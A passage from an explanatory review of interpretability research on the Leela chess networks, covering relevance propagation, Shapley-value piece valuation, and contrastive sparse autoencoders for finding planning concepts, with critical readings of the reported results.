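The input x₂ always lowers the output, yet its share of the relevance can be negative, zero or positive. This matters for both Leela's convolutional networks and its transformers, since both contain long chains of weighted sums. A heatmap made with such a rule depends partly on how training happened to arrange the calculation, so a comparison between a strong and a weak network could reflect differences in that arrangement.

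The plain ε rule passes this test, but it can still divide by small values, which Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) consider the main drawback of current LRP methods. Suppose two inputs contribute 1 and −0.99 to a neuron with a relevance of 0.75. Dividing by their sum of 0.01 gives shares of 75 and −74.25, which would dominate a heatmap. With ε = 0.1, the shares shrink to about 6.8 and −6.75, but they then add up to only 0.07, so over 90% of the neuron's relevance is lost.

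Leela's design requires further choices of LRP rules. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (Otsuki, Iida and colleagues, 2024) argues that conventional LRP does not fully account for residual blocks, and adds a rule for splitting relevance where a block's output joins its input. Squeeze-and-excitation units need a rule for products, and transformers need rules for attention. *AttnLRP* (2024) supplies such rules for transformers and treats the freedom to design them as an advantage, because it allows more faithful explanations than multiplying gradients by inputs, which it found noisy.

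Poupart's own test, in the TDHook paper, suggests a different conclusion. It used the language model GPT-2 to compare several attribution methods with activation patching, the replacement test that Jenner and colleagues ran on Leela. The results of one LRP-based method depended on the rules it used, and only methods closely related to the gradient tracked the patching results. The successful rules did not conserve relevance the way traditional LRP rules do. The tests in *AttnLRP* and the TDHook paper differed, and neither used a chess network, so they don't settle which rule is best for Leela. They do suggest that a map that conserves relevance may still be a poor guide to what would happen if an activation were changed.

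### Naming the concept behind a heatmap

Even a perfectly reliable heatmap would show only which inputs mattered to the output, not what the network computed from them. For example, if a map for a queen move marks the queen and an enemy knight, the network may have detected that the knight attacks the queen, that the queen can take the knight, or that both pieces are near the king.

Some conclusions do not require knowing the agent's concepts. The *Description of Supplementary Files* for a study of Atari-playing agents describes LRP heatmaps of an agent playing pinball. The agent ignored the flippers throughout the game and scored by nudging the table. A chess researcher could similarly use heatmaps to look for pieces that do not affect a given evaluation.

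Researchers at Fraunhofer HHI introduced concept relevance propagation (CRP) in 2022 as an extension of LRP to fill the gap. CRP restricts the backward pass to chosen parts of an intermediate layer, such as a single channel, and produces a separate heatmap for each. According to *Concept Relevance Propagation*, the method can show which concepts a network uses and where they are in the input. A person still has to work out what each channel stands for, usually from the examples that activate it most.

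lczerolens version 0.2.0 included a class for this, CrpLens. Its documentation says little more than that it computes a heatmap for a board, and no chess findings from it seem to exist. Poupart returned to the idea in the TDHook paper with an image classifier and the concept "striped". Instead of relying on single channels, that experiment used a concept direction of the kind a linear probe finds. The resulting maps were more faithful to the concept when Poupart replaced the highlighted pixels and measured the effect, but they did not single out a clear region of the image. The same combination would work in principle with the direction for "the queen is attacked", and Poupart's work on sparse autoencoders offers another source of features to map.

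### Valuing pieces by removing them

Taking a piece off the board is a more direct way to find out what it contributes. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) does this with Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. The players are all the pieces except the kings, and the payoff is White's winning probability, which Spinnato computes from the engine's evaluation. A one-pawn advantage for White becomes about 59%.

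The value of a piece *i* among *n* pieces is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where *S* runs over all sets of the other pieces and *f*(*S*) is White's winning probability with only those pieces and the two kings on the board. Put differently, one adds the pieces to the bare kings in a random order, notes how much the probability changes when piece *i* arrives, and averages over all orders. The values add up to the difference between the full position and the 50% that the bare kings start from.

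Unlike the piece-value notebook, this method gives separate values to two pieces of the same type. In one of Spinnato's examples, a black rook hemmed in by pawns contributes 0.32 to Black's chances, while White's free rook contributes 0.56 to White's. In another, a white pawn on f4 counts in Black's favour because it blocks checkmates that White would otherwise have. Spinnato also compared Stockfish with Leela on a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Both engines rated White's position as better, but Stockfish gave White's rook on f6 a far higher value than Black's queen on h8, while Leela gave the two about the same value.

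Removing pieces has its own drawbacks. The number of possible boards doubles with each piece, so the practical limit is about 14 pieces besides the kings, which takes roughly five minutes per position. Many of the reduced boards could never arise from the original game. When a board is illegal, the code switches the side to move, and if that fails, it scores the board as a draw. Kings get no value. Spinnato also warns that a piece's value is an average over many boards, so it does not measure the effect of removing only that piece from the actual position. Because the method evaluates positions with the whole engine, its values also reflect the engine's search.

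A researcher could apply removal to Leela's network without the search. A simple test would use the 512 positions from the piece-value notebook, delete one piece at a time from all eight boards in the input, and record the change in the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss. If the queen's value in the strong network were still lower than the rook's, the gradients would no longer be enough to explain that result.

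## Finding planning concepts with contrastive sparse autoencoders

In the 2024 paper, Poupart uses contrastive sparse autoencoders (CSAEs) to generate candidate concepts, which neither probes nor heatmaps can do. Poupart compares lines of play instead of single positions because a plan unfolds over several moves.

### Concepts that explain a choice between lines

The idea of comparing lines comes from work on AlphaZero. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes static concepts, present in a single position, from dynamic ones, which appear over a sequence. For a car, being on the highway is static and accelerating is dynamic.

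To find a dynamic concept, they ran AlphaZero's search from a position and took the line it chose, along with lines it rated lower. They then looked for a vector *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t at every depth t

Here z⁺_t and z⁻_t are the network's activations after *t* moves of the chosen line and of a rejected line. If AlphaZero chose a line because it makes the pieces more active, *v* might measure piece activity. Reversing the inequality covers plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. The method leaves out pairs of lines that the search rates about equally, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

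The next test, whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, eliminated 97.6% of the vectors. A test of whether a concept was new to human play eliminated 27.1% of the rest. Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0%, 33%, 25% and 38% to 42%, 58%, 42% and 44%. Each player had only 12 to 16 puzzles per stage. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth player solved only one more than before. There was no control group, so easier puzzles or practice could explain part of the gain.

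### How the autoencoder works

Poupart keeps the comparison between good and worse lines but learns a whole dictionary of features at once, using a sparse autoencoder. It converts the activations *h* into a list of features *f* and then tries to rebuild the activations from them:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e), ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or on to some positive degree. Each column of W_d is a direction in activation space, and ĥ adds up the directions of the features that are on. Training minimises

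L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |f_i|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. On its own, the second penalty can be reduced without making the features sparser, because halving every feature and doubling every column halves the penalty but leaves ĥ unchanged. Poupart prevents this by multiplying each |f_i| by the length of its column.

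Only a few features can be active at a time, which is meant to make each one represent a single recognisable thing. The loss doesn't guarantee this, since it can also be low when the autoencoder rebuilds the activations using a feature that responds to two unrelated patterns.

### Separating common and differentiating features

From a root position s₀, Poupart follows a good line and a worse line for *t* moves and joins the activations for the root to those for each later position:

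h⁺ = [h(s₀); h(s_t⁺)], h⁻ = [h(s₀); h(s_t⁻)]

The autoencoder encodes both. Poupart divides its features into common features *c* and differentiating features *d*, and adds a contrastive loss:

L_contrast = ‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. The first part is zero when the common features have the same values for both lines. The second is zero when no differentiating feature is on for both. With one feature of each kind, the loss works like this:

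| Case | c⁺ | c⁻ | d⁺ | d⁻ | Contrastive loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean separation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The common feature differs | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| The differentiating feature is on for both lines | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Turning off all the differentiating features would also bring this loss to zero, but the autoencoder would then reconstruct the same activations for two different positions and get at least one of them wrong. Another loss term trains the common features to reconstruct h(s₀) on their own, so that they encode information about the root.

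This scheme is poorly suited to concepts that both lines have to different degrees. Suppose king safety is 5 after the good line and 3 after the worse one. Representing it with a single common feature would add a penalty of 2, and with a single differentiating feature, a penalty of 15. The autoencoder could avoid both penalties by using a common feature with value 3 for both lines and a differentiating feature with value 2 for the good line only, but a person would then have to recognise the two features as parts of one concept.

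A more serious problem is that a differentiating feature can mark any difference between the lines, even one that had no effect on the choice. If a rook ends up on d1 in one line and on e1 in the other, a feature for "rook on d1" fully satisfies the loss.

### The training data and the fit

Poupart took positions from about 20,000 games in the archives of TCEC, a competition between chess engines, leaving out the opening moves. The training set contained lines from 200,000 root positions, and the test set contained lines from another 20,000.

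Unlike Schut and colleagues, Poupart generated the lines from the network's outputs without running the search. Poupart tried choosing moves by weighted sums of the value, the expected length of the game and the policy score, and played each version against the policy alone. Choosing by value alone did badly, with an average score of −0.55. The best combination weighted value and policy equally and scored −0.05, roughly level with the policy. The final lines probably come from the policy, since lczero-planning's *saes*, the repository of trained autoencoders, stores them in a folder called "lc0-10-4238.onnx-policy". If so, a "good" line is one that the network rates highly, which may not be the best play.

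The worse lines come from moves other than the preferred one. The paper describes no filter for pairs of nearly equal value, so some labels may reflect an almost arbitrary preference. Poupart acknowledges that the sampling could have biased the results, and leaves open how deep the lines should go and how many moves the good and worse lines may share.

The autoencoder works on one square at a time. It takes 256 numbers as input and has a dictionary of 2,048 features. About 73 of these (3.6%) are active at once, which is a lot for a person to read for a single square. The rebuilt activations have an R² of 0.81, meaning they account for 81% of the variation in the originals. The figures are almost the same on validation data, so the autoencoder has not merely memorised its training examples. The missing 19% could still matter for play, because a rare tactical detail may contribute little to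 the total variation.

### Reading the features

To interpret a feature, Poupart looks at the positions that activate it most and draws its values on the board. The paper shows two hand-picked examples, each with two boards from the feature's top 16.

Poupart links the first feature to protection. On one board it activates on the king, on a traditionally safe square for the king, and on the path between them. On the other, the black king is in danger, and Poupart suggests that bringing back the queen might be a safe move. The second feature seems to represent rook threats. On one board a black rook should move to the marked square to give check, and on the other a white rook should capture a knight.

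These interpretations are possible, but four boards can't establish them. A check and a capture are different kinds of threat, and many positions contain one or the other. The top examples also leave out positions where the feature is only weakly active. A stronger test would use a short program to label thousands of positions for rook threats and measure how often the feature's activity matches the labels. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* uses chess and Othello because they allow this kind of test.

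Other features clearly failed. One is active mostly on the square a1, regardless of the position. Another is active on almost every square of one board and inactive on a different board, which Poupart attributes to the feature memorising a particular line of play. Some features also change meaning between White and Black. The network's input flips the board when the turn changes, so after an odd number of moves, the same place in the activations can stand for a1 in the root position and a8 in the later one. Poupart suggests pairing only positions with the same side to move.

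Reading 2,048 features by hand would take too long, so Poupart also grouped them automatically and drew the groups as a tree. Grouping features by when and where they are active works, but grouping them by their directions in activation space fails, since the directions are no more alike within a group than between groups. Many features fall outside any clear group, and the groups have no labels. On the paper's project page, Poupart lists the reviewers' criticism that the grouping serves no purpose, admits to having no clear idea how to fix this and considers removing the grouping. Poupart argues in the paper that a human may always have to check the interpretations, since an automatic interpreter would be another black box.

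### Can the features tell good lines from worse ones?

If the separation works, the differentiating features should indicate whether a position came from a good line or a worse one, and the common features should not. Poupart tested this with a linear probe on positions outside the training set. The last column below is not in the paper but is calculated from the precision and recall, assuming the test set contains equal numbers of good and worse lines.

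| Features given to the probe | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common (c) | 0.541 | 0.534 | 0.537 | 54% |
| Differentiating (d) | 0.575 | 0.557 | 0.566 | 57% |
| All | 0.584 | 0.571 | 0.578 | 58% |

Going by these scores, the probe did better with the differentiating features than with the common features, as intended, though only by about three percentage points. Poupart writes that it did better with the common features.

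The paper doesn't state the class balance. Equal numbers of good and worse lines are the most natural assumption, because the probe's training formula pairs one of each. A coin flip would then give an F1 of 0.5. Always answering "good" would give 0.667, higher than any score in the table, with only 50% accuracy. If there were two worse lines for every good one, a coin flip would give an F1 of 0.4, and the results would look considerably better.

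Assuming the two classes are equal in size, the probe is right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 20,000 test positions, this difference is probably not due to chance, but it is small, and the paper gives no margins of error. The reviewers called the scores "barely above threshold levels".

The test's design may partly explain the low scores. The probe probably sees one square at a time, and an empty corner may contain little evidence about the quality of a line. Some pairs may also be nearly equal. The paper reports no baseline probe on the original activations, which would have shown whether the autoencoder lost the information or the activations never had much of it in linear form.

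The remaining checks gave mixed results. Of the common features, 153 are active less than 0.1% of the time, while 119 differentiating features and 58 common ones are active more than 10% of the time. Poupart also clustered the test samples twice, once using the common features and once using the differentiating ones. The two sets of clusters hardly matched, which suggests that the two kinds of feature represent different things. But neither set was clearly more specific to a square, a line or the quality of the play.

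### Differences between layers and training stages

In a smaller study, Poupart trained sparse autoencoders without the contrastive loss on different layers of a 10-layer network at four stages of its training. More features were active in later layers, and fewer in stronger versions of the network. Poupart suggests that later layers hold more complex information and that training compresses it, perhaps into sharper features. The samples that activated features most also overlapped between versions, in a pattern that might mean earlier layers have more universal features.

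Poupart warns against drawing firm conclusions and notes that the size of the activations differs between layers and versions. Unless the training corrected for this, it may partly explain the differences in feature counts. Doubling the activations quadruples the reconstruction error but only doubles the penalty on features, so with the same λ the autoencoder would use more of them.

*Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), an earlier version of *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, compares the playing strength of different layers in a 15-layer Leela transformer. The researchers switched off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and used the policy output to pick a move from what remained. They then ran a tournament of 27,200 games between the resulting players.

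Playing strength rose from 354 Elo at the input to 1,004 after the sixth layer. The next six layers added only 117 points, and the last three added 1,143. The ranking of moves stayed far from the final ranking until late in the network, and some middle layers solved puzzles that the full network got wrong. The middle layers may contain chess information in a form that the policy output can't yet use, so their low playing strength does not prove that they contain little of it.

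In the later version, Sandmann and colleagues examined these "forgotten" puzzles, which a middle layer solves but the final layer doesn't. A probe could still predict the third move of the solution in up to 79% of them, compared with 90% of solved puzzles. A planning concept that an autoencoder finds in a middle layer may therefore belong to a plan that the network later discards, so the choice of layer matters a great deal. Reviewers complained that the CSAE paper didn't clearly explain which layers Poupart had used.

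### Testing features by changing them

The CSAE paper does not test whether changing a feature changes how the network plays. After the reviews, Poupart planned such a test and a comparison with ordinary autoencoders. Poupart's poster for an ICML 2024 workshop reports a first attempt at both.

The experiment used puzzles from the chess site Lichess. Poupart replaced the network's activations with the autoencoder's rebuilt version, switched off one feature at a time, and measured how much worse the reconstruction became and how much the network's perplexity changed. Perplexity is high when the network gives the correct moves low probability. According to the poster, CSAE features affected performance more, while ordinary features affected reconstruction more. This is the best evidence for the contrastive method, but the poster shows it only as a density plot and doesn't quantify the difference.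 The poster also doesn't connect the effects to the concepts. Switching off the "rook threat" feature, for example, might make the network worse at puzzles in general without affecting its rook moves more than its others. Poupart lists "shallow feature relevance analysis" among the limitations.

A larger experiment on another kind of chess model gives reason for caution about sparse autoencoders. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026) trained a 12-layer language model on the written moves of Lichess games. The researchers edited the model's activations as if the piece it was about to move were missing, then measured how much probability went to moves that would be legal without that piece. Without any edit, these moves received 41% of the probability, since moves by other pieces remain legal. Edits based on linear probes raised this to 89%, while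 those based on sparse autoencoders left it at about 41%, an improvement that was statistically detectable but too small to matter in practice.

The study's explanation is that an autoencoder learns whatever features make reconstruction efficient, which need not correspond to pieces and squares. The same could be true of Poupart's features. But the probes in this comparison had labels for every piece on every square, and no such labels exist for a plan that nobody has named. The edits also concerned piece locations rather than planning, and the edited model reads text instead of a board.

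Changing how Leela represents a concept can improve its play. Sandmann and colleagues used human-written terms from the Stockfish engine's evaluation to find the direction in Leela's activations that would make it give less weight to the opponent's threats. Pushing the activations in that direction just before the last layer raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, a far larger gain than random directions produced. With the best push strength, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed but failed 129 it had previously solved.
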